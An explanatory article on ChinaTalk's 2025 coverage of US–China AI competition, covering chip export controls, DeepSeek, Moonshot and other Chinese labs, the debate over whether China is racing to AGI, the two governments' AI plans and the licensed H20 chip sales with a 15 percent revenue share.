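# ChinaTalk in 2025: the AGI race debate, the AI Action Plan and chip sales to China

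## ChinaTalk and the state of US–China AI competition in early 2025

ChinaTalk is an American newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. Its founder and editor-in-chief, Jordan Schneider, left the hedge fund Bridgewater in 2017 for a scholarship at Peking University. He started ChinaTalk during the three years he then spent in China. By July 2026, when he described its history in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, it had also become a small think tank with about five researchers. In 2025 it covered three linked disputes: whether China was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive work; what the American and Chinese governments' AI plans showed about each side's aims; and whether the United States should let Nvidia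 sell AI chips to China.

Many issues of the newsletter are transcripts of Schneider's interviews. The rest are staff essays, guest columns and translations from Chinese, which the editors annotate in brackets. When the US government publishes a new chip rule, Schneider gathers a few specialists for an "emergency pod", sometimes the next day. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, redistributes the podcast but says on its *ChinaTalk* page that it has no editorial control over it. Guests include Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser; Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*; Lennart Heim, who studied AI computing power at the think tank RAND; and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

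### Chips and the rules before 2025

A large language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets those numbers by running enormous amounts of text through the model. It takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, so the speed of arithmetic and of the links between chips matters most. Inference means running the finished model to answer a user's question. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch weights and a record of the conversation so far from memory. The arithmetic units often sit idle while this data arrives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, shortens the delay.

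Nvidia dominates the market for these chips and owns CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program them. A lab that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, has to rewrite much of its code, regardless of the chips' rated speed.

Export controls forbid companies to ship listed goods to certain countries without a licence. In October 2022 the Biden administration applied them to AI chips bound for China. The rule covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed only the data exchange and sold the resulting chip to China as the H800. In a January 2025 ChinaTalk guest post, Heim and Huang judged that for the Chinese lab DeepSeek's work, the H800 performed about as well as the H100 sold in America. An October 2023 update removed the test of data-exchange speed and so covered the H800. Heim and Huang wrote that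 real restrictions began only then. In December 2024 the administration also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only when it was sold separately. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came with HBM already attached, so it remained legal to sell there.

Sullivan had set the policy's aim in a September 2022 speech, saying that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. The older approach had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. Taken literally, the new aim would justify cutting China off from everything, but the policy never went that far. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, a November 2025 interview, Schneider asked why. Sullivan cited the risk of retaliation, the wish to separate national security from ordinary commerce, and the need to bring allies and American companies along. These concerns led to the slogan "small yard, high fence",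 which meant tight controls on a short list of goods. Sullivan conceded that the 2022 interconnect test "didn't make sense" and that Chinese firms had managed to stockpile chipmaking equipment.

Schneider thought the biggest missed opportunity was in that equipment, whose exports to China had doubled and then doubled again. Washington could have stopped all Dutch and Japanese sales with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods that contain or depend on American technology. Sullivan replied that coercing allies has long-term drawbacks, though he admitted he could not prove it. He argued for restraint by citing 2025, when China responded to Donald Trump's 145 percent tariffs by restricting rare earth supplies and Washington backed down. But China's response to tariffs on nearly all goods is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a tighter rule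 on lithography machines.

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion rule, the last and widest of its chip rules. It applied worldwide, letting eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, capping how many most other countries could import, and keeping the ban on sales to China. It also controlled the weights of certain AI models, though not those of public models, as Heim explained on a Lawfare podcast. In *EMERGENCY POD*, Schneider, Heim, Miller, Patel and the chip-policy specialist Jimmy Goodrich discussed who could build data centres under the rule.

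Heim and Huang expected the rule to close some of the gaps that smugglers used, if the government could enforce it. Soon afterwards, Schneider relayed an opposing worry that cloud companies abroad might turn to Huawei's chips if they could not get enough Western ones, especially now that DeepSeek's models ran on Huawei's. Neither expectation was tested, because Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

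### DeepSeek

ChinaTalk covered DeepSeek before most of the American press did. On 27 November 2024 it published *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a long interview that chief executive Liang Wenfeng had given to a Chinese business outlet in July. Liang said his goal was AGI. He said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had come back from abroad, and that most were fresh graduates, late-stage doctoral students or people a few years out of university. Liang's quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the ban on advanced chips. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing its models, because rivals would catch up anyway and its real asset was a team that kept learning. Schneider added in brackets that AI research rewards sharp people in their twenties in a way that chipmaking does not, and that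 China has many of them.

The introduction overstated the evidence about DeepSeek's stock of chips. The company admitted to having 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. ChinaTalk repeated Patel's guess that it had 50,000 chips of the newer Hopper generation, and called this "orders of magnitude more compute power". A full-strength Hopper chip does about three times the arithmetic of an A100, so 50,000 of them would have roughly sixteen times the power of 10,000 A100s, which is only one order of magnitude more.

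DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Ball (2025) noted in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that it was the first to match OpenAI's o1 publicly. DeepSeek had reported in December that it trained V3, the model R1 is built on, for $5.6 million. Technology shares plunged and a debate over export controls broke out, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).

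ChinaTalk published three replies in about two weeks, all in favour of keeping the controls. The first, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), was an interview with Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. Brundage argued that if scarcity made labs better, Washington ought to take away the American companies' chips too. Even if distillation, the training of a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one, worked perfectly and gave everyone the best possible model, a country would still need chips to run many copies of it at once, on cyber defence, cancer and homework. Brundage considered the controls imperfect but not counterproductive.

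Heim and Huang noted that the reported training cost covered only the final run and excluded staff, earlier experiments, data and buildings. DeepSeek had used about 2,000 H800s, a chip that predates the meaningful restrictions, and the controls would affect Chinese data centres only when they expanded or replaced such equipment. AI companies use 60 to 80 percent of their computing power (compute, for short) to serve users, so a shortage would limit that service before it stopped any single training run. More efficient methods also help labs with more chips, because a technique that lets a small lab reach a given level lets a larger one go past it.

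They quoted Liang as acknowledging a fourfold compute disadvantage, but the quotation supports their case less than they suggest. In the interview, Liang was estimating how inefficient Chinese methods were. He put the loss at twofold in model design and training and another twofold in the use of data, so a Chinese lab needed four times the compute for the same result. Export controls did not directly cause this gap in know-how, which DeepSeek was closing. Liang's plain complaint about the chip ban is better evidence.

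The third reply came from Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub. *DeepSeek*, ChinaTalk's interview with Xu, presents the company as an oddity. It had about 150 engineers, no pressure to sell anything, and its own data centre, a habit from its origins in a hedge fund. Its engineers wrote code at a level below CUDA to get more out of each chip. Xu attributed its openness to pride, saying that Chinese programmers wanted to see Western firms use their work, and he warned against generalising about China from one lab.

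### Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba

On 11 July 2025 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi* essay concluded that DeepSeek had not been a wild exception after all. Moonshot differed from DeepSeek in nearly every respect Xu had listed. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Meta and Google. The company had raised about $1 billion from outside investors, the largest of which was Alibaba, and had to answer to them.

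The essay also argued that the shortage of compute pushes Chinese teams towards new algorithms. K2 only partly supports this, because Moonshot relied mostly on a published method and its own skill in scaling it up. V3 and K2 are both mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, for each token. V3 uses 8 of 256 experts and K2 uses 8 of 384. Moonshot's engineers wrote that they had tried other designs, found none that truly beat DeepSeek's, and kept its architecture with four changes.

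That recipe was available because DeepSeek had published it, and DeepSeek's success seems to have changed minds at Moonshot. In February 2024 Yang had said it would be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away. After K2 came out, the engineer Justin Wong gave three reasons for releasing it openly: it won attention that a closed service would not have, outside developers did work that Moonshot lacked the staff for, and anyone could check its results, which ruled out cosmetic tricks.

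Zixuan Li, head of overseas business at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), gave ChinaTalk a more commercial account on 29 October 2025. The Cognitive Revolution, a partner podcast, reposted the conversation as *China's AI Upstarts*. Li put the core team at 100 to 200 people, many of them doctoral students, and said it had no preference between returnees and graduates of Chinese universities. Only about ten colleagues knew that Li had studied at MIT. Z.ai paid less than ByteDance or Alibaba. It trained its models in mainland China, on the chips it had, and served foreign customers from Singapore so their data stayed outside China. It used Chinese chips for some jobs and Nvidia's for others, depending on the speed a customer needed.

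On openness, Li explained that American companies will not send their data to a Chinese service but will run a Chinese model on their own servers. Z.ai had kept its flagship closed in 2024, then learned from R1 that a lab could become famous for an open model and still earn money around it. Because Li sells the product, Li's enthusiasm about the market is less credible than the admission that performance did not yet match the top closed models.

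ChinaTalk covered Alibaba, whose Qwen family was the most widely used of the four, mainly through *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest column by Afra from September 2025. The company had pledged 380 billion yuan (about $50 billion) over three years for AI infrastructure. In his introduction to the column, Schneider noted that American cloud companies were spending far more. He added that Alibaba and ByteDance mostly wanted Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, because Huawei would not make enough Ascend chips in 2025 or 2026 to absorb the money. The introduction also repeated a ranking by the researcher Nathan Lambert in which Qwen and DeepSeek were the only Chinese labs at the frontier. That ranking seems inconsistent with a ChinaTalk essay from two months earlier, which quoted Lambert calling K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin".

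That same September, Alibaba released Qwen3-Max without downloadable weights, and AI Central found that Alibaba's later top models all stayed closed too. Junyang Lin, who led the research behind Qwen's open releases, resigned in March 2026 (Willison, 2026). In January 2025, Brundage and Schneider had both doubted that Chinese openness would last, but they expected the state to end it once models became dangerous. Alibaba closed its top models first, for commercial reasons. The state may follow. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) relayed a report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their weights.

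### The gap between American and Chinese models

Estimates of how far China was behind depend a good deal on the starting date. Brundage put R1 about two months behind o1, which is right counting from o1's full release in December 2024, but the gap was four months counting from OpenAI's preview in September. R1 was also a favourable case for China because the method was new, simple and not yet scaled up. In late 2025, Z.ai's GLM 4.6 was about 65 rating points below the leaders on LMArena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. A gap of that size means GLM 4.6 would win about two in five comparisons with a leading model.

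In July 2026, Schneider estimated that China had been 18 months behind the US when ChatGPT came out, then 9, then 12, and was now 5 or 6 months behind. Two months earlier, he would have said 9 to 12. The two-month gap of January 2025 therefore did not reflect the trend, and anyone who concluded from R1 that China had caught up was at least a year and a half early.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, changed estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that benchmarks from the first hours after a launch can overstate a model's ability. The result largely held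 up. Four weeks later, Chatham House found K3 third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. Public rankings still understate the gap because American labs keep their strongest systems private, as Heim and Huang cautioned in 2025.

Schneider thinks the ranking of models is the wrong thing to watch. By ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world still had ten or twelve times as much compute as China in July 2026, and serving a model to millions of people takes far more compute than training one. K3 counts against the part of Heim and Huang's forecast that concerned training, since Moonshot reached the edge of the frontier despite that shortage. Their claim about deployment has held up better, at least inside China. Abroad, open release gets around the shortage because American cloud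 companies can run K3 on their own chips once the weights are public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this lets a Chinese lab use capacity other people have paid for.

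## Whether China was racing to AGI, and what the two governments' plans showed

In early 2025 many American officials and executives treated an AI race with China as a fact. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI described China as determined to overtake America by 2030. In 2024 a congressional commission had advised Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-style effort to reach AGI (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). These warnings were based on the assumption that China was also trying to reach AGI first. An anonymous writer tested that assumption in ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, dated 2 April 2025 in the site's archive.

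The essay is a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. They argue over whether Chinese leaders, labs and investors are "AGI-pilled", which the writer defines as thinking that AGI is likely within years and that this justifies very large investment now.

### The Believer and the Skeptic

The debate starts with the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, which called for the development of 通用人工智能 in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The phrase is the Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks instead of just one, such as recognising faces. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI then, so the leaders must have meant human-level AI. The Skeptic points to how officials used the phrase afterwards. A couple of months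 later, an opinion piece in the party newspaper People's Daily cited the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The industry ministry listed the phrase alongside the metaverse in a funding round, and asked for data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, about a hundredth of the size of the big American clusters.

This is the Skeptic's best evidence, because officials had to decide what the phrase meant and chose the modest reading. The Believer answers that the evidence was nearly two years old. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the same newspaper about a transition from "weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" is much harder to interpret as software with many uses. But Gao runs a laboratory, not a ministry, and the Believer cannot show that the leadership shared his view.

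Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi thanks to DeepSeek's success. The Skeptic notes that hardware firms such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's work report promised AI in phones and computers. Beijing had also made Baidu wait months for a licence to open its chatbot to the public in 2023. A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted it first would probably not do that. The Believer replies that a government can believe in AGI and still be cautious, and that Chinese experts who worry about extinction must think very powerful AI is possible.

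The Believer has a stronger case on the labs. Liang was openly aiming for AGI, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Baidu's Robin Li disagreed, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence. Some founders clearly believed in AGI, and the next question was whether anyone with a lot of money agreed with them.

In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the AI industry over five years, or $28 billion a year. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, planned to spend $100 billion a year, all of it on computing power, while the Chinese money was also meant for robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft. Alibaba's three-year pledge, which the essay put at $52.4 billion, came to about $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024.

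These sums show that Chinese companies had less to spend, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies believed. The writer says the essay is about intent, not capability, but a gap in spending reflects both. Alibaba looks committed when measured against its own past, since its three-year pledge exceeded everything it had invested between 2015 and 2024. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, also called AGI the company's ultimate goal. The Bank of China's trillion yuan is better evidence for the Skeptic. A state bank that wanted AGI above all could have put the whole sum into it, but this one spread the money over half a dozen industries, although its chairman did name computing centres as a priority.

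American companies were building clusters of 100,000 AI chips, but nobody in China was. The Believer blames export controls. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for ten such clusters, but scattered them across small sites, many of which were underused. The Skeptic concludes that the main obstacle was a lack of belief in AGI rather than a lack of chips.

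That does not follow, because the controls also affected which chips China could buy. The H20, which Nvidia sold in China to replace the H800, was weak in raw computation and better suited to running models for users than to training them. A lab that believed in AGI but could buy only H20s, with no assurance of getting more, might not have built a giant training cluster either. The scattering does show that the state had not ordered the country's chips to be pooled, which it could have tried whatever their quality.

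The writer judges that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy. There was no clear evidence that senior leaders expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. The writer concedes that the question treats China as a single actor, when founders dreamed of AGI and policymakers wanted practical gains. The writer ends by saying that the judgement might change if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources while changing their tone in public. The verdict is sounder for the government than for labs and investors, because it rests on choices Beijing was free to make, while labs and investors had fewer choices.

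The cluster test also covers only the American approach to building AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) reported a month later, in *Wuhan's AI Development*, that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring other routes to AGI, based on embodied AI. The Skeptic had already answered a similar point about local governments by saying that plenty of research programmes would have produced AGI if they had worked. That is a fair reply about capability, but a programme that fails can still have aimed at AGI.

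### The AI Action Plan and the AI+ Plan

The White House published its AI plan on 23 July that summer, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own on 26 August. Zhang (2025) compared them for ChinaTalk in *China's New AI Plan*. The White House science office, the AI adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser led work on the American plan. Dean Ball, then at the science office, was its primary staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The American plan is a list of recommendations that still have to be negotiated with other agencies. The Chinese plan is a directive to every ministry and province, and Zhang expects ambitious officials to study it for hints of what Beijing will reward. Zhang does not think being a directive makes the Chinese plan more likely to succeed, because the American plan is far more specific about who should do what.

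The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. China's State Council, in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), instead set targets for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Zhang takes penetration to mean a share of the country, but the text does not define it, and a phone with a built-in assistant might count. As Zhang notes, there is no objective way to measure success, so the targets mainly give officials a reason to start AI programmes.

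Zhang counted "national security" 24 times in the American plan and once in the Chinese one. The Chinese use comes in an item on public safety, near disaster prevention and policing. The White House plan has a section on the Defense Department, while the State Council's plan doesn't mention the armed forces.

The two governments had similar goals for open models, and Zhang traces both positions to DeepSeek. The White House wanted leading open models "founded on American values" and proposed easier access to computing power for researchers and start-ups. The State Council encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work.

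Zhang finds Beijing more willing than Washington to replace workers. The State Council promotes "unmanned" services alongside human ones in fields from law to logistics, and Beijing has put restructuring ahead of jobs before, when state firms laid off 34 million people between 1995 and 2001. The Chinese plan has a line about protecting employment, but English translations differ. In Zhang's version, officials would assess the risk that AI poses to jobs. In a translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they would use AI to assess employment risk, which is a much weaker safeguard. Zhang is a little hard on the American plan, describing its research on jobs as only a study of existing data. The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also includes a research hub that would plan for a range of possible effects on workers.

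The White House also recommended stronger export controls. It wanted the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies to find where chips were being diverted, and to check more buyers in high-risk countries (Crowell & Moring, *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). It also wanted officials to explore chips that could verify their own location, according to BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China*. For chipmaking equipment, it wanted new controls on subsystems, because America and its allies restricted the major machines but left many of their components uncontrolled. It also proposed a strategy to induce allies to adopt matching rules, according to WorldECR's *AI 'Action Plan' paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025). Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's special adviser on AI, supported the equipment controls,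 but told Schneider in late 2025 that the administration "just haven't done it yet" (ChinaTalk, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, 2026).

Neither the Chinese plan nor the American plan's chapters on innovation and infrastructure mention AGI. Commentators often cite the Chinese omission as evidence that Beijing is not racing to AGI, but nobody infers from the American one that Americans are not pursuing it. The State Council did call for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", which is close to what the Skeptic had found missing in April. Zhang is careful about drawing conclusions from such omissions. The Chinese army almost certainly has plans for AI, even if the State Council doesn't mention them. The Chinese plan is a public directive to provincial officials, so it is good evidence of what Beijing wants from them, which is to spread AI through the economy.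 It cannot rule out a separate project, though a very large one would need so many chips and so much power that outsiders might notice.

### Reasons to stay ahead, and doubts about the race

A country can compete for dominance in AI without believing that AGI is near. Two former Biden officials gave ChinaTalk reasons for the United States to stay ahead that depend little on whether Beijing believes it is. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded on 4 September 2025, he divided the competition into races to reach the frontier, to spread AI around the world, and to adopt it in the economy and national security.

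Chhabra assumed that Chinese technology firms could not refuse to help the army and intelligence services, so the firms that sold them cloud computing would sell them AI too. China has the engineers, electricity and capital, and lacks only the chips, which it will eventually make itself whatever Washington does. But Anthropic expected "transformative capabilities" within three years, and Chhabra argued that if this was even 60 or 70 percent likely, "we shouldn't try to make this a close race".

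Much depends on the three-year forecast, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing it. Chhabra's main example was hacking. He said an Anthropic demonstration suggested that someone could repeat the breach of the credit agency Equifax for under fifty cents' worth of AI use. That worry looked justified by July 2026, when, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had led the White House to set up what amounted to a licensing system for frontier models.

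Buchanan, who discloses that he advises Anthropic, also sees three contests: building the best models, spreading them abroad, and using them for national security. He fears that America could build the best models and still lose the third contest. He points out that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany worked out how to use it. He says a lead in computing power only gives America time, and "we get zero points" if Washington wastes it.

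Buchanan also says the chip controls make sense even to people who do not believe in AGI, because China could use the chips for nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. Chhabra's interview weakens this argument. He acknowledged that such chips do run nuclear models, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect, and Schneider put the share at perhaps one or two percent. The controls can still be justified without AGI, but only by uses such as hacking and military cloud services.

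Schneider was more sceptical than either guest about how decisive AI could be. He told Buchanan it seemed "rather foolhardy" to bank a nation's whole future on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because an enemy that is behind in data centres can cut the power to its rival's or fly drones into them. He told Chhabra he would probably not trade Japan as an ally for a better frontier model. Buchanan agreed about superintelligence but would not give up America's lead in AI. Chhabra thought Washington could keep both its allies and its lead.

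Other critics think the race is largely an American story that benefits American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that story through years of lobbying. In 2017, while seeking billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, Sam Altman warned intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In its comments to the White House on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in support of requests that included looser copyright rules. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger argument, that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

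A party with a stake in the debate can still be right, and the companies involved want different things. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. Settling the dispute therefore requires looking at what China is doing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), by Kyle Chan, finds Chinese companies competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products. The four largest American cloud companies, meanwhile, had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to policy and partly to export controls, which make it nearly impossible to match American computing power. That makes it hard to tell how Chinese companies would behave if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

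Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) questions whether anyone can win decisively. Among users of the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. This is good evidence that no single lab keeps its lead for long, but a country still leads if its labs take turns at the top.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that even if China is not racing, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Transformer reported one anecdote that fits this warning. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

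### Beijing's view of AGI in 2026

In March 2026 China's new Five-Year Plan promised to "explore" paths to 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The next sentence promoted general-purpose large models, using a different Chinese term. In a ChinaTalk guest essay, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian (2026) argues that this makes it much harder to read 通用人工智能 as just general-purpose AI. The argument is convincing about the term's meaning, but the wording is not strong evidence that Beijing is committed to building AGI. The plan's executive summary leaves AGI out, and Transformer reads the sentence about exploring paths to it as a sign of caution. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Ball, who had drafted much of the American AI Action Plan, said something similar on a podcast in December 2025 and added that it could be dangerous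 if Beijing came to believe in AGI late.

Qian also writes that many American researchers expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI that writes software builds its own successors. Many Chinese scientists instead expect a slower loop, in which a model predicts how the physical world will respond, acts on it through a robot, and learns from the result. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds this view, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Xi did not mention AGI at that session, according to the newsletter High Capacity.

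Some Chinese labs are also pursuing the American version, though they don't use its name. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese labs regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. Five months earlier, Chhabra had said that Anthropic's engineers used the company's model for about 90 percent of their tasks.

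The word AGI can also suggest more interest in AGI than there is. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian looked in autumn 2025 at "Way to AGI", a Chinese site with more than two million visitors. Only two of its hundreds of documents discussed AGI as a concept, and much of the rest was about making money from AI.

This is a problem for the method of the April 2025 essay. A lab can automate its own research without a national project or a speech about AGI, so the signs the writer proposed to watch for might not appear even as Chinese labs moved towards AGI. There has been some movement on both signs anyway. By mid-2026 DeepSeek was partly state-owned, and its valuation rested partly on expected state support, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But a stake in one lab falls well short of centralising the country's computing power, and Transformer had found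 no concerted move to do that earlier in the year.

The tone has changed mostly on safety. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI carried a risk of "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, though she was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggested in the same forum that Beijing had treated the dangers of advanced models as remote while Chinese models lagged, and took the dangers more seriously now that Chinese models were near the frontier. That fits an earlier finding in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) that Beijing adjusts its balance between control and growth according to how strong it thinks China's technology is.

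The day before Xi spoke, the party's top theory journal published an essay on AI. In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati took it as a sign that the party was leaning towards a broad idea of human control that includes protecting people's judgement and power. Western debates put more weight on the danger that superintelligence poses to human survival. By the Believer's reasoning, leaders who fear losing control of AI must think very powerful AI is possible, but Xi's remark supports that only if he meant control in the Western sense. Even then, the remark is poor evidence of a race, because leaders who fear losing control have a reason to hold their own labs back. That same month, ChinaTalk asked whether Xi would license the first Chinese model to match Mythos, lock it down or let it spread freely.

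## The H20 chip: banned in April 2025, sold for a 15 percent share in August

About two weeks after the AI Action Plan called for stronger export controls, the Commerce Department licensed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip whose sale there it had blocked in April. The October 2023 export rules limited a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory speed, so Nvidia designed the H20 with an arithmetic speed just below the limit and very fast memory.

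### The ban, the reversal and the 15 percent

The Commerce Department can stop a sale quickly by sending a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence to ship a certain product to a certain place. The letter takes effect without a published rule and binds only the companies that receive it. Nvidia got one on 9 April 2025, the day Trump raised tariffs on China to 125 percent, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted by TipRanks, the requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, because such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308.

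Shipments stopped when the letter came. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive export licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had allowed the sales in exchange for rare earth magnets, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Rhodium Group noted that officials also began to claim the ban had always been a bargaining chip. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reason given in April, which was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, because obtaining magnets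 would not reduce that risk.

The government issued the licences in early August. On 11 August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15. The licence requirement stayed in force, so the government could stop approving sales at any time.

The legal basis for the payment was doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. Several former officials cited the 2018 act to Export Compliance Daily (2025), and a serving official told it that the licences did not mention the payment. Nvidia told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation, and that the demand might expose it to lawsuits, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia warns Trump's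 demand for 15% H20 revenue cut risks litigation*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cited a precedent from 1998, when the Supreme Court struck down a charge on exported cargo even though Congress had approved it.

Reason (2025) said the deal might technically survive a challenge. One defence is that H20s go to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, so they may not count as exports from any American state. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, considers the payment illegal but concedes that the Supreme Court has not settled this point. The defence does not apply to the 2018 act, which bans fees wherever the chip ships from.

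In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision interpreting that ban. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, it could lose the licences. Dong argues that rival chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs could sue instead. A House bill, Rep. Kamlager-Dove's *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (2025), would outlaw such fees and require the government to return any it had collected.

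### What the H20 is good for

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent. That week Schneider brought Lennart Heim and Chris Miller back for an emergency episode, and Miller asked Heim to go through the numbers.

The H20 does arithmetic at about one seventh of the speed of the H100. But it reads its memory about a fifth faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with roughly 3.35, as one would expect since it has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the H100 has five.

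In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once and uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. It therefore spends most of its time on arithmetic, and an H20 takes about seven times as long as an H100. In inference, the chip fetches the weights again for every token, so memory speed matters more. If the weights take up 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times, so the H20 can generate an answer faster. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it then uses each fetched weight for several users' tokens, and the H20's slower arithmetic matters again.

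Reasoning models made the H20 more valuable than when Nvidia designed it. They may write thousands of reasoning tokens before a short answer, and labs use some of that output to train the next model. So Heim thought the chip now helped with development as well as with serving users. He accepted that the H20 was a poor training chip and that the controls still achieved their aim for training. But he doubted that anyone could write a rule precise enough to block training and allow everything else. A lab used to Nvidia's software might prefer a slow H20 to Huawei's chips, which overheated and had immature software. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported one group's allegation that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility it used to train a large model.

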